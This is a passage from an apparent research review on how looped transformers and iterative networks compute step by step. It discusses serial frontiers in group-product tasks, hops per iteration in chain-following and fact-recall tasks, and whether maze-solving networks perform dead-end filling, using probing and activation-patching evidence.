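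So networks with the same kind of frontier can store their results in opposite ways. Most behave like the loop, but the A₅ network behaves more like the local rule. It might also repair itself in another way, such as by recomputing a value from several earlier positions at once.

Splitting the damage by layer showed that values travel between positions mainly through the attention of the block's first layer. That attention carried nearly all the damage that crossed from one position to another, and the second layer's attention carried less than a tenth as much.

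### Measurements that come too late

Once a looped network's answer has settled, we learn almost nothing about whether it computes step by step by leaving out one iteration. The test is based on the idea that the answer should get worse if each iteration performs a necessary step.

If G is one application of the block with the input held fixed, and h is the starting state, then the state after T iterations is G^T(h). Every iteration applies the same operation, so leaving out any one of them gives G^(T−1)(h), the state the network would have reached by stopping one iteration earlier. If the frontier reached the end before then, the answer doesn't change. In a run of 30 iterations, a loop that finished at iteration 20 and a scan that finished at iteration 5 would both pass the test.

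Zhang and colleagues saw this in an early set of 64 networks. Fifty of them solved at least eight strings of length 24, and in all 50, omitting an iteration left every solved answer correct. But the slopes of τ_max ranged from 0.39 to 0.70 across the set, so the networks were not all doing the same thing at the same pace.

The researchers prove that the problem extends to other common measures. Once the hidden state reaches a fixed point, where G leaves it unchanged, the similarity between successive states is constant. So are the Jacobian (the table of derivatives that describes how a small change in the state affects the next one) and any diagram of the computation based on the network's activations at that stage. None of these limits what the earlier states could have been. A similar result holds when the state has almost stopped changing, provided that the block shrinks small differences.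 On solved strings, the states of the networks in the early set changed by less than 1% per iteration over the last third of the run.

The researchers then compared how well various measures, taken on strings no longer than those in training, predict accuracy on longer ones. They trained 16 networks for each task from different random starting points. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the measure ranks the networks in exactly the same order as their accuracy on longer strings, and 0 means it doesn't help predict that order.

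| Measure on training lengths | S₄, logarithmic schedule | A₅ | Running sums modulo two |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far the frontier gets on 32 elements | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Similarity of successive late states | −0.02 | −0.77 | 0.01 |
| Path independence | 0.31 | −0.66 | 0.21 |

Anil and colleagues measured path independence by starting a network from another string's final state. The progress of the frontier was the better predictor in all three tasks. The late measures were predictive on A₅, where some networks learned the task and the rest collapsed, because a collapsed network stops changing early. They had no predictive value among networks that had all learned the same kind of method.

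### What transformers without a loop learn

If looped transformers use a serial frontier even though a scan would be faster, ordinary transformers should be tested on the same problems. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) gave the first detailed reasons to expect something other than a loop. It studied finite-state machines, which read a string one symbol at a time and move between a fixed set of states, and proved that a transformer can reproduce any such machine on a string of length T with a depth proportional to log T. Each layer computes how a stretch of input would transform any starting state, and the next layer combines the transformations of neighbouring stretches, as the scan does. For many machines, though probably not for those based on A₅ or S₅, a fixed depth is enough.

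They also trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines, using strings of 100 symbols. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on every machine, including those based on A₅ and S₅. With at most 16 layers, these networks could not have processed the symbols one per layer. But the researchers said they were not claiming that the networks had learned the constructions in their proofs. On running sums modulo two, accuracy fell when a string had an unusual number of ones, which is consistent with a network counting the ones after seeing too few examples of some counts. The networks also did badly on strings longer than those in training.

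In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) examined the hidden states of language models trained on products over S₃ and S₅. They used strings of 100 elements and mostly started from the pretrained 160-million-parameter model Pythia. Their main test uses two strings that differ only in the first element. They run the network on one string, but at a chosen layer they replace all the hidden states up to some position with those from the other string's run, then check whether the network gives the other string's final answer. The number of positions they have to replace to get that answer would grow by the same amount with each layer if the network ran a sequential algorithm, and exponentially if it ran a scan.

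It grew exponentially from layer to layer, and probes for the running product improved at a similar rate. Some models seemed to run a scan directly, while others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even and found the rest with a scan-like method. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation in any of them. They describe these patterns as necessary but not sufficient for the corresponding algorithms, so a network that produces them might still work differently in detail.

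Networks trained in other set-ups don't learn a scan that covers the whole string. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained transformers, mostly with four layers, on strings of 100 elements from many groups. Beyond a short opening stretch, the networks typically identified only a class of possible products and guessed within it. On A₄, the group of 12 even rearrangements of four objects, one network named the right class of four products in 99.96% of cases but the exact product in only 24.98%, about what guessing among four would give. Shuffling the earlier elements hardly changed its predictions, so it was using little more than the counts of each element. After five million training updates, an S₄ network was still exact only up to position 9. If each layer doubles the stretch covered, four layers reach only 16 positions, which may partly explain why the networks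 were exact only near the start. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* likewise reports that transformers trained directly on the hardest group problems fail even on strings of the length they were trained on.

Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary transformers learn parallel scans on these problems, and that weight tying, which shares the weights across iterations, makes networks learn the serial frontier instead. To isolate the effect of tying, they trained networks that all pass the input through 12 layers but have between 1 and 12 distinct layers. They made the less tied networks narrower to keep the total number of weights equal. These are the average shares of correct positions on strings of length 64, twice the training length.

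| Distinct layers out of 12 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₄ | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| A₅ | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The fully untied networks did worst on S₄, and on A₅ no network with three or more distinct layers learned the task. But all the scores are low, each is an average over only three runs, and two distinct layers did better than one. When the researchers kept the width constant instead, the untied networks had up to ten times as many weights, and they scored slightly higher than the fully tied ones on both groups.

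This control measures accuracy and doesn't identify a mechanism. Zhang and colleagues support the claim that untied transformers learn scans by citing Liu and colleagues, who had declined to say which solutions their networks found. Li and colleagues provide better evidence, but their models were larger, mostly pretrained, and trained on longer strings. Direct measurement has established the serial frontier in tied networks well. The contrast with untied networks is plausible, but nobody has yet measured both behaviors in matched networks.

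Repeating the same layers does not, in principle, prevent a network from working in logarithmic depth, as a scan does. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) constructs a transformer that repeats a group of layers about log₂ n times to decide whether two points in a graph are connected. But a scan requires each position to find the value 1, 2, 4 and then 8 places back, which is difficult without position markers. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained some looped networks with learned markers. These networks still developed a linear frontier, and extra iterations still corrected errors at late positions. They also failed beyond the training length, so the researchers could not measure how τ_max grew over enough lengths to classify them by that test.

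### Learning the step and learning the chain

Theory suggests that A₅ and S₅ should be equally hard, since both belong to the class of problems for which a fixed number of layers is probably never enough. But under the standard training plan, looped transformers learned A₅ in some runs and S₅ in none. Zhang and colleagues traced the difference to learning how to combine two elements, which for S₅ requires a table of 120 × 120 products, four times as many as for A₅. Their smallest networks learned to combine pairs in A₅ in about 4,000 training steps but had not learned to do so in S₅ after 40,000. A larger network learned the S₅ pairs in 6,500. When the researchers taught the larger networks to combine pairs first and only then lengthened the strings, all ten runs succeeded on S₅, with the frontier advancing one position per iteration.

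Forcing the order from outside, by revealing one element per iteration as in the researchers' calibration, didn't help. The networks learned running sums modulo two but failed on both A₅ and S₅. On A₅, they failed even with a loss after every iteration. The imposed schedule matches the speed of the frontier that networks develop on their own under T = n, and the researchers can't fully explain why it is harder to learn.

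Zhang and colleagues also used the running-sum data of Schwarzschild and colleagues, which has 32-bit training strings and 512-bit test strings. Of four looped transformers trained with T = n, two learned a frontier that moved at the same speed at every length. These two got every bit right on 100% and 96% of 128-bit strings, but on none of the 256-bit strings. The other two failed at 64 bits. The convolutional networks of Bansal and colleagues solved the 512-bit strings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that local filters, which force a linear frontier, also protect it from interference by distant positions, whereas attention leaves it exposed to the rest of a long string.

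All of these networks have at most 25 million weights and solve artificial problems with a known answer at every position. Zhang and colleagues did not apply their measure to pretrained looped language models, where differences in how a model splits text into tokens and formats its answer would complicate the timing.

### Serial networks without a visible frontier

The networks so far were trained to output the running product at every position, so each position ends up holding its own. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) graded only the final result. Their looped transformers receive a starting state and a list of operations, such as relations to follow from one entity to the next, and must output the final state. *Beyond the Training Horizon* compares two existing designs, both trained on inputs of up to 12 tokens.

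One design that receives its input once and trains with a random number of iterations developed a frontier much like the one above. The intermediate states became readable at successive positions, and the region of strong attention advanced about one or two positions per iteration. The researchers tested this on 14-step problems by replacing the state at position 5 with one from a run with a different start. In 90.6% of cases, position 6 then held the state that follows from the replacement, and in 73.4% the final answer changed to match.

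The other design receives the input again at each iteration and runs for as many iterations as there are tokens. It keeps the current state only at the position where it will give its answer, and its attention moves one operation along the list per iteration. Readouts at that position gave the correct intermediate state every time, even on inputs of 15 tokens, while readouts at the operations' positions were mostly wrong. Both networks work through the list in order, but only one would show a frontier if we traced where answers settle along the string. The designs differ in several ways besides their schedules, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference is responsible.

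*Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) studies a similar case with running sums modulo two. It groups the hidden states at the answer position into a few clusters and describes the run as moves between them, in effect a small finite-state machine that advances with the iterations.

Some problems can also be solved without the full sequence of intermediate states. In one task used by Liang and colleagues, each step multiplies the current number by a given one, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. If the multiplier 10 is followed by 5, a starting number s becomes 10s + 1 and then 50s + 6, which leaves 6 whatever s was, so the earlier steps no longer matter. On this task, networks solved problems longer than those in training, even though their early intermediate states were hard to decode and the sequence became clear mainly near the end. Earlier steps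 can't become irrelevant in group products, because every operation is reversible and every earlier element still affects the result. On tasks with that property, successful networks of the second design had far more complete sequences of intermediate states.

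## Does one iteration correspond to one step of an algorithm?

In the previous section, the frontier of a looped transformer advanced by half a position, one position or two positions per iteration, depending on the training deadline. This counts against the common assumption that each iteration of an iterative network carries out one step of an algorithm. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) gives the assumption some theoretical support by proving that a looped transformer can reproduce written step-by-step reasoning, with one iteration for each written step. But the proof only establishes that suitable weights exist, and training may find different ones.

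Most of the networks in the previous section had to output an answer at every position, so they were trained on all the intermediate results. Chain-following tasks are a stricter test because the network outputs only the answer at the end of the chain and is never trained on the intermediate results, although an observer knows them all.

### Four hops around a ring

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, used a task from Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models* (2025). The network receives the arrows of a ring of 16 numbered nodes in shuffled order, then a start node and a number of hops, and must name the node where those hops end. If the arrows include 3→11, 11→6, 6→2 and 2→9, then four hops from node 3 end at 9. The obvious method is to find the arrow that starts at 3, which leads to 11, then the arrow that starts at 11, and so on. Training grades only the final answer,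 not whether the network passed through 11, 6 and 2. But it includes questions of every length from 1 to 15 hops, so the network has also practised the shorter questions whose answers are those nodes.

Instead of walking one arrow at a time, the network could double the distance each round, like the parallel scan, by having every node look up where its successor points. After one round, node 3 stores a pointer to node 6, two hops away, and node 6 stores a pointer to node 9, also two hops away. After a second round, node 3 stores a pointer to node 9, four hops away. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) reports such doubling from layer to layer in ordinary transformers trained on a related chain-following task.

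Doubling also shows that "one step per iteration" can mean two different things. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, analysed a simplified looped transformer that decides which nodes of a graph are connected. Its hidden state is a matrix, and its block multiplies three copies of that matrix together. If P is the matrix that spreads information along one edge, the state after t iterations is, apart from a correction that training introduces,

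P^(3^t)

Information has then spread over 3 edges after the first iteration, 9 after the second and 27 after the third. The block performs the same operation every time, but the first iteration adds only 2 edges and the third adds 18. An iteration can therefore be one step of an algorithm even when it moves information more than one edge along a chain.

### One block eight times, or 32 separate layers

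Sesodia and colleagues compared a block of four layers that runs eight times with an untied network of 32 separate layers. Both pass the input through 32 layers, but the untied network has eight times as many weights. The researchers trained each network five times from different random starting points and counted a run as successful if it reached 80% accuracy at every length from 1 to 15 hops. The outcome depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training update moves the weights.

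| Learning rate | Looped, successful runs | Untied, successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The looped network learned the task over a wider range of learning rates, but the untied network could learn it too. At the highest rate, two of five untied runs succeeded with an added loss at layers 8, 16 and 24. The two designs differ in more than weight tying, since only the looped network received a signal marking the current iteration and started with its layers' contributions set to zero. On rings of 32 nodes, one of three looped runs learned six hops, and no other run of either kind learned more than one.

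Success rates don't show how a network finds its answer, so the researchers trained probes to predict each node of the walk from the hidden state after each layer, at the position just before the answer. A node counted as decodable once its probe was at least 50 percentage points more accurate than a probe trained on shuffled labels. The table gives the first layer at which each node was decodable on four-hop questions, for three runs of each network at the learning rate of 0.0003. In the looped network, layers 1 to 4 are the first iteration, layers 5 to 8 the second, and so on.

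| Network | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, run 1 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Looped, run 2 | 8 | 13 | 20 | 24 |
| Looped, run 3 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Untied, run 1 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied, run 2 | 17 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied, run 3 | 25 | 28 | 32 | 31 |

The looped network forms what Sesodia and colleagues call a staircase, in which the nodes of the walk become decodable in order, several layers apart. In the first untied run, nothing beyond the start node is decodable for 25 layers, then all three intermediate nodes and the answer become decodable between layers 26 and 30. The other untied runs follow this pattern less closely. In one, the first hop becomes decodable at layer 17, and in another, the answer becomes decodable one layer before the third hop.

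This clear difference doesn't establish that the untied network does all its computation in the last few layers. The probes are linear and read one position, so they would miss nodes encoded nonlinearly or at other positions. Applying the loss at intermediate layers also produced a staircase in the untied network, though an uneven one, so a staircase can come from this loss as well as from weight tying.

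Even in the looped network, one iteration doesn't always correspond to one step. In all three runs, no hop is decodable yet after the first iteration. Run 1 then makes one hop per iteration, while run 3 makes two hops in its third iteration.

### More, as many or fewer iterations than hops

If each iteration made one hop, a network with four iterations could not make an eight-hop walk. Sesodia and colleagues tested this with three looped networks that ran for 16, 8 and 4 iterations. Their blocks had two, four and eight layers respectively, so each network had 32 layers of computation in total.

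With 16 iterations, two of the three runs examined made about one hop per iteration. They finished an eight-hop walk by iteration 12 and showed no further hops after that. With eight iterations, all three runs made roughly one hop per iteration, except that the first hop took about two iterations and a later iteration contained two hops. With four iterations, the two runs examined made several hops within single iterations and reached the answer in the last iteration.

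Dividing the eight hops by the iteration at which the walk ended gives a rough average pace.

| Layers in the block | Iterations available | Walk ended by iteration | Hops per iteration | Layers per hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 0.7 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The number of hops per iteration triples from the top row to the bottom, while the number of layers per hop hardly changes. Block size and the number of iterations change together in this comparison, so the increase could come from a bigger block doing more in one pass, rather than from the network adapting to the number of iterations it has, as the researchers conclude. Zhang and colleagues provide the evidence that the number of iterations itself matters, because they varied it without enlarging the block.

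On a ring of 16 nodes, 12 hops forward lead to the same node as 4 hops backward, so a network might take the shorter backward route. One run with 16 iterations did not take this route. On 12-hop questions, probes could decode all 12 nodes of the forward walk, but the three intermediate nodes of the backward route stayed below the threshold.

Some runs don't fit the staircase. The third run with 16 iterations answered 99% of the eight-hop questions correctly, but hops 2 to 7 never became decodable. It also answered 96% of the four-hop questions correctly, and again the second and third hops stayed well below the threshold. This run may store the nodes in a form that a linear probe can't read, or it may not visit them one by one. In a run with eight iterations, the third hop never became decodable on four-hop questions, but that run also answered only 65% of them correctly. Readouts through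 the network's own output layers are less regular than the probe results, and follow the walk in only one run for each number of iterations.

### Finishing another run's walk

Sesodia and colleagues applied activation patching to test whether the network uses the states that the probes read. They ran the network on two questions about the same ring with different start nodes. Partway through, they copied the hidden states at the position before the answer and at the answer's first digit from one run (the donor) into the other (the receiver), then let the receiver finish.

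In the researchers' illustration, the receiver starts at 3 and would answer 9 after four hops, while the donor starts at 0 and would answer 7. If the receiver gets the donor's state after iteration 2, it answers 7. On six-hop questions, two of the five runs with eight iterations gave the donor's answer every time once the patch came after the second iteration, and a third run did so 97% of the time. A fourth run gave the donor's answer every time only once the patch came after the sixth iteration. The fifth run, which answered only 76% of these questions correctly without a patch, gave the donor's answer 46 to 70% of the time.

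The copied state therefore determines whose walk the network completes. This doesn't show that the network holds a current node and looks up the next arrow, because a state that recorded only the donor's start node could also produce the donor's answer if enough iterations remained, and so could a late state that already contained the answer.

To address this, a second test gives the donor and receiver the same start node but different rings. Suppose the donor's ring leads from 3 to 5 in two hops. If the copied state just means "now at 5", the receiver should follow its own arrows from 5 and end at a node that neither donor nor receiver would have reached alone. This outcome rose above the chance rate of 6% in only one of the five runs, where it reached 19%, and never in the networks with 16 iterations. So the patching confirms that the network uses these states, but not that they work as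 a simple pointer to the current node.

### Chains of remembered facts

In the ring task, the input includes the arrows. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) instead studies chains whose links the network has to remember from training. For example, to complete "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a network has to recall that the performer is John Lennon and then that his spouse is Yoko Ono. The study uses invented entities and relations. The network receives a starting entity and a list of relations, and during training it is graded only on the final entity.

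Two-hop questions show why repeating a block might help. In one experiment, networks learned 40,000 single facts and saw 95% of them in two-hop training questions. They were then tested on combinations of the remaining 5%, which they knew only as single facts. A four-layer transformer failed completely when its layers ran once, had some success when they ran twice, and learned faster when they ran four times. In an untied network with eight layers, the intermediate entity became readable only around layer 7, too late for the remaining layers to look up the second fact. A repeated block can look up the same facts on every pass, so any fact it can use for the first hop is also available for the second.

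Results on longer chains rule out one lookup per iteration, though the evidence above might suggest it. The researchers trained networks on a graph of 200 entities and 10 relations, adding longer chains only once a network had reached 95% accuracy on shorter ones. The table shows how far each network got.

| Iterations in training | Longest chain learned | Hops per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 hops | 2.2 |
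| 7 | 16 hops | 2.3 |
| 8 | 16 hops | 2.0 |
| Random, 2 to 8 | 22 hops | 2.8 (at 8 iterations) |

Running more iterations after training extended the range to 17 hops for the network trained with six iterations and to 24 hops for the one trained with eight. With far more iterations, the right answer's lead over the strongest wrong answer shrank again. Bansal and colleagues call this kind of decline overthinking.

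Dividing hops by iterations can mislead if the network doesn't need every hop. In an earlier version of the graph, networks trained on chains of up to 40 hops did well on chains of 80, which seemed to mean that a single layer was computing several hops. Kohli and colleagues then patched hidden states in a 60-hop example and found that only the last few relations had much effect on the answer. In that graph, the last few relations nearly determined the final entity, whatever came before. The numbers in the table come from a redesigned graph in which each relation sends the 200 entities to 200 different entities, so no earlier hop becomes irrelevant.

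Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, probed the network that Kohli and colleagues had trained with six iterations. On ten-hop chains, they measured how far from the start of the chain they could decode every entity. The typical count was 1 entity after the first iteration, then 3, 5 and 8 after the next three, so the iterations added one, two, two and three hops.

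They then changed the current entity partway through. They replaced only the part of the hidden state that the probe uses to distinguish entities, at the position of the relation that had produced the current entity. The replacement came from a donor with a different current entity and the same relations still to follow. One iteration later, probes read the next two entities of the donor's chain in 81 to 98% of cases and the third in 31 to 71%, while the fourth was almost unaffected. This agrees with the undisturbed network's two or three hops per iteration. When they patched after at least one iteration, the final answer matched the donor's chain in 79 to 97% of cases, compared with 10 to 21% for random changes of the same size.

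The network also kept its original answer in more than 99.5% of cases when the donor had reached the same entity by a different route. Here the state seems to hold the current entity regardless of the path taken, which the second patching test on the rings failed to show. However, these interventions were all on one trained network.

The same study suggests that the number of hops per iteration depends on what the network has had to learn. Massoli and colleagues trained three networks with a random number of iterations. Once the networks had learned to solve 13-hop chains, each additional iteration let them solve chains 1.7 to 1.9 hops longer on average. After further training on chains of up to 19 hops, each iteration added two or three hops.

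The number of iterations needed to recall a single fact also varies. Massoli and colleagues taught looped transformers the birthplaces, employers and other details of up to 100,000 invented people. When only the final answer was graded, the networks spread each lookup over much of the available time. With 20,000 people, nearly all of the information was readable after 2 iterations in a network trained with four, and after about 4 in one trained with eight. With 100,000 people, the same networks took 3.8 and 6.7 iterations. When the researchers instead graded the answer after every iteration and gave each iteration its own output adjustment, nearly everything was readable after the first.

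### Making the same block take one hop or two

*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* returns to walks in which the arrows are in the input, with ten nodes, a two-layer block and questions of up to eight hops. The researchers graded only the final answer and recorded the most common readout after each iteration. Of 12 networks trained with eight iterations and differing only in random seed, five advanced one node per iteration. Two advanced two nodes per iteration, reached the answer early and stayed there. The other five were less regular, and some of their readouts jumped around the ring.

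The pace can also change within one network. One of the networks trained with six iterations advanced by 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 nodes in iterations two through six. Weight sharing makes every iteration apply the same function, but each iteration starts from a different hidden state, so the distance moved along the chain can vary.

To test whether the hidden state controls this, the researchers froze the last network's weights and let it finish an eight-hop walk in six iterations. They then trained two versions of a small linear map that adjusts the state before a seventh iteration, one to make the network reach the node one hop past the answer and the other to make it reach the node two hops past. The map treats each position separately, so the frozen block has to look up any arrow stored at another position.

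On graphs that were not used to train the network or the map, the seventh iteration moved one hop in 48.2% of cases without any map and in 99.6% with the one-hop map. With the two-hop map, it moved two hops in 98.2% of cases. So the same weights can move either one hop or two in a single iteration.

Reusing a map gives weaker control. Applying the one-hop map before two successive iterations gave the right node in 93.6% of cases, but accuracy fell to 56% at the third iteration and to about chance by the eighth. Reuse also worked better in some networks than in others, partly in line with the pace each had learned on its own. The table shows accuracy after two successive uses of the same map in five networks trained with six iterations.

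| Nodes advanced, iterations 2 to 6 | One-hop map twice | Two-hop map twice |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 94% | 68% |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 23% | 98% |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 18% | 85% |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 20% | 92% |
| Irregular | 83% | 29% |

Repeated two-hop steering worked well in the three networks that normally advance two nodes at a time, but repeated one-hop steering worked badly. This suggests that the map mostly selects a move the block has already learned.

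Much of the selection happens through attention. An attention layer computes a pattern, which sets how strongly each position draws on each other position, and values, which are the information collected from those positions. Suppose one run is at node C, and its graph contains C→D. A second run is at node A, and its graph contains A→B and C→E. Copying the pattern of one selected attention head from the first run into the second should make the second run look up C in its own graph and return E. Across three networks, this happened in 77.8% of cases. Copying the head's complete output instead should make the second run return D, which happened in 80.9% of cases.

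The researchers then swapped attention patterns between runs steered towards one hop and runs steered towards two, while each run kept its own values. Giving the one-hop runs the two-hop patterns raised their share of two-hop answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse swap raised the share of one-hop answers in the two-hop runs from 0.5% to 78.5%. Attention patterns therefore account for much but not all of the effect. The researchers had chosen these three networks because their readouts showed both paces, so the percentages may not hold for a typical network.

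Training a network on its intermediate steps changes which moves it can make. In a final experiment, the researchers trained five pairs of networks with identical starting weights and training questions. One network in each pair received a loss only on the eighth iteration's answer, while its twin was also trained to name the correct next node after every earlier iteration. When run for a ninth iteration, the networks trained only on the final answer stayed on it, while the twins moved on by one node. With a map, the twins could always take one hop but managed two in only 13.2% of cases. The networks trained only on the final answer took one hop in 66.5% of cases and two in 50.5%.

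## Do maze-solving networks fill in dead ends?

In the chain-following tasks, every node had exactly one outgoing arrow, so networks differed mainly in how fast they moved along the chain. A maze has junctions, so a solver has to discard the branches that lead nowhere. Known algorithms do this in visibly different ways. One of them, dead-end filling, also makes a characteristic mistake on mazes with loops, so researchers can compare a network's errors, as well as its intermediate outputs, with those of the algorithm.

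### Dead-end filling on twelve cells

In this maze, the start is A, the goal is L, and lines mark open passages.

```
A — B — C — D
    |   |   |
E — F   G   H
|   |
I   J — K — L
```

A dead end is a cell with only one open neighbour. Dead-end filling closes every dead end except the start and the goal. Closing a cell can turn its neighbour into a new dead end, so the algorithm repeats until none remain.

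| Round | Cells closed | Cells still open |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | all 12 |
| 1 | G, H, I | A B C D E F J K L |
| 2 | D, E | A B C F J K L |
| 3 | C | A B F J K L |
| 4 | none | A B F J K L |

The six remaining cells are the path. Cell C, a junction, loses its neighbors G in the first round and D in the second, and only then becomes a dead end. A side branch therefore takes as many rounds to disappear as its longest arm has cells.

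*The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains why filling dead ends solves a maze without loops. Closing a dead end never removes part of the solution, and every cell off the path eventually becomes a dead end. The order doesn't matter. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) describes a learned system that starts with every open cell of a 30×30 maze switched on and switches off one randomly chosen dead-end cell per move. It needs up to 290 moves but performs the same algorithm.

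Brown University's *Lec20 whiteboard* (2022) describes two better-known methods. Breadth-first search explores all routes from the start at once. Here it reaches B after one step, C and F after two, and L after five, by which time it has visited all 12 cells. Depth-first search follows one route until it hits a dead end, then returns to the last junction. It visits only six cells in going from A to L if it tries down before right and left, but all 12 if it tries right first, then left, then down.

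Both searches start at one cell and extend outward, whereas dead-end filling starts with the whole maze and shrinks it from many places at once. On loop-free mazes, all three methods find the same path. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026) uses this to train a model on several solutions of each 8×8 maze, including one from each of these methods, that reach the same result through different steps.

Dead-end filling and breadth-first search can give different results when a maze has a loop. Suppose we open the wall between G and H, so that C, D, H and G form a ring. None of these four cells is a dead end, and none will become one. Dead-end filling closes I and then E, and stops with ten cells open, six on the path and four in the ring attached to it. Breadth-first search still finds the six-cell path.

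### Two routes that narrow to one

The mazes of Schwarzschild and colleagues are images. Schwarzschild's dissertation explains that the generator draws a random tree on a grid of points, so the maze has no loops, and then turns the points and the links between them into cells. Each cell is 2×2 pixels, and a border adds three pixels on every side, so a 9×9 maze becomes a 24×24 image and a 13×13 maze becomes a 32×32 image. The network labels every pixel as on or off the path, and one wrong pixel makes the answer wrong.

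In 2021, the researchers trained networks on 50,000 mazes of size 9×9 and tested them on 13×13 mazes. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes in 20 iterations and more than 70% in 25.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also plotted the readouts of a network trained with six iterations. At iteration 4, the readout shows two routes leading away from the start. Over the next iterations, the network's confidence rises for pixels on the right route and falls for the others, until the readout matches the answer at iteration 7. It is still correct at iteration 8, but a few pixels flip at iteration 9. They saw a similarity to known search algorithms, and named depth-first and breadth-first search as the classical methods for mazes.

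The second route's disappearance fits dead-end filling, which would leave a long side branch partly open for several rounds, but it would also fit a search that explored two routes and dropped one. The filters' limited reach may contribute too. After four iterations, a pixel's readout can depend only on pixels up to 4 × 4 + 4 = 20 away, while a 13×13 maze is 26 pixels wide, so some uncertainty about the route might be unavoidable.

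The network's ninth iteration was not another round of dead-end filling, because it flipped pixels when no dead ends remained and the algorithm had nothing left to change. This network had no recall and was running beyond its training length, so its hidden state may have degraded.

A second trace gives a clearer order. In *NeuralSolver*, Esteves, Vasco and Melo (2024) trained a different iterative network, built around a convolutional LSTM (a block with a gated memory at each position). It takes a maze and outputs only the next move (up, down, left or right). For each iteration, the researchers coloured the parts of the maze where the hidden state still differed from its final value.

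The dead ends settled first. At iteration 90 on a 35×35 image, the only visible differences left traced the path between the player and the goal. Esteves and colleagues wrote that the network "appears to learn a parallel algorithm" that begins with the dead ends. A search that spread from the goal would more naturally settle near the goal first, so this order favours dead-end filling. The training graded only the next move and didn't require this order.

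The evidence is still a few pictures, judged by eye. They show when the state stops changing, which is not the same as when the network has classified a cell. In another example with a larger maze, the network predicted the next move without first isolating the whole path.

### Bigger mazes and replaced hidden states

Bansal and colleagues tested their 2022 networks on much larger mazes than those in training. Networks with recall and progressive loss, trained on 9×9 mazes with at most 30 iterations, solved 97% of 59×59 mazes on average. Without progressive loss the average was 83%, and without recall it was zero. On 201×201 mazes, they reported 74 solved out of 100, and 20 of the 26 failures had one wrong pixel out of 166,464. They also showed a solved 801×801 maze, which took 20,000 iterations, or about 100,000 layers.

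Training doesn't always produce such a network. When Esteves and colleagues trained this design ten times with recall and progressive loss, the networks averaged 91% on 59×59 mazes, with a standard deviation of 27 points. Nine nearly perfect runs and one near-total failure would give about these figures. Bansal and colleagues excluded networks that scored below 99% on their training mazes, which removed one in five of those with recall.

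As with the running sums, success on larger problems doesn't show which operation the block repeats. A loop-free maze has only one path from start to finish, so breadth-first search and dead-end filling would score the same. Accuracy on mazes has since become even less informative. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026), for example, describes an iterative network that solves 99.9% of 1,000 test mazes.

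The number of iterations provides a little more evidence. Convolutional filters pass information straight through walls, so in a network with recall, information can travel between any two parts of a 13×13 maze in five or six iterations. Yet the networks with recall and progressive loss took 22 iterations on average to solve mazes of that size. The filters' limited reach explained much of the delay for running sums in 2021, but it leaves most of the delay here unexplained. A procedure that follows corridors around their bends would account for the extra iterations.

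The researchers also disturbed the hidden state with noise or zeros after the first iteration, as they did for running sums. In another test, they replaced the hidden state after 50 iterations with the state from a different maze. The table shows the average number of iterations that the networks with recall took to solve 13×13 mazes.

| Training | Undisturbed | Noise | Zeros | Other maze's state |
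|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive loss | 22.1 | 25.1 | 22.5 | 28.8 |
| Loss on last iteration only | 23.5 | 35.7 | 35.0 | 33.9 |

The networks with progressive loss still solved every maze, and the others with recall solved at least 96%. Networks without recall solved none after any of these disturbances. The replication that had to rewrite the code for the perturbation tests didn't exactly reproduce these results or those for the flipped bits in the running sums.

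In a related test, the researchers waited until a network had solved a maze, then moved the goal two steps closer to the start. Networks with recall corrected their answer within a few iterations. Plain dead-end filling would make the same correction, because the end of the old path has become a short dead end.

Plain filling would fail after the swap between mazes, however, because it only closes cells. If it started from the finished picture of another maze, many cells on the correct path would already be closed, and it could not reopen them. It would also fail from a state in which every cell was closed. The learned system that switches off one cell at a time has the same limitation. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* notes that the system's starting state matters because its search rates an empty board as better than the solution.

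A different local procedure would give the same final pictures as dead-end filling and also recover. For each passage, it stores one mark in each direction. The mark from cell i to its neighbour j records whether the start or the goal lies somewhere behind i:

mark(i → j) = 1 if i is the start or the goal, or if mark(k → i) = 1 for some other neighbour k; otherwise 0

A cell other than the start or goal counts as part of the path if it receives a 1 from at least two neighbours. All marks update at once.

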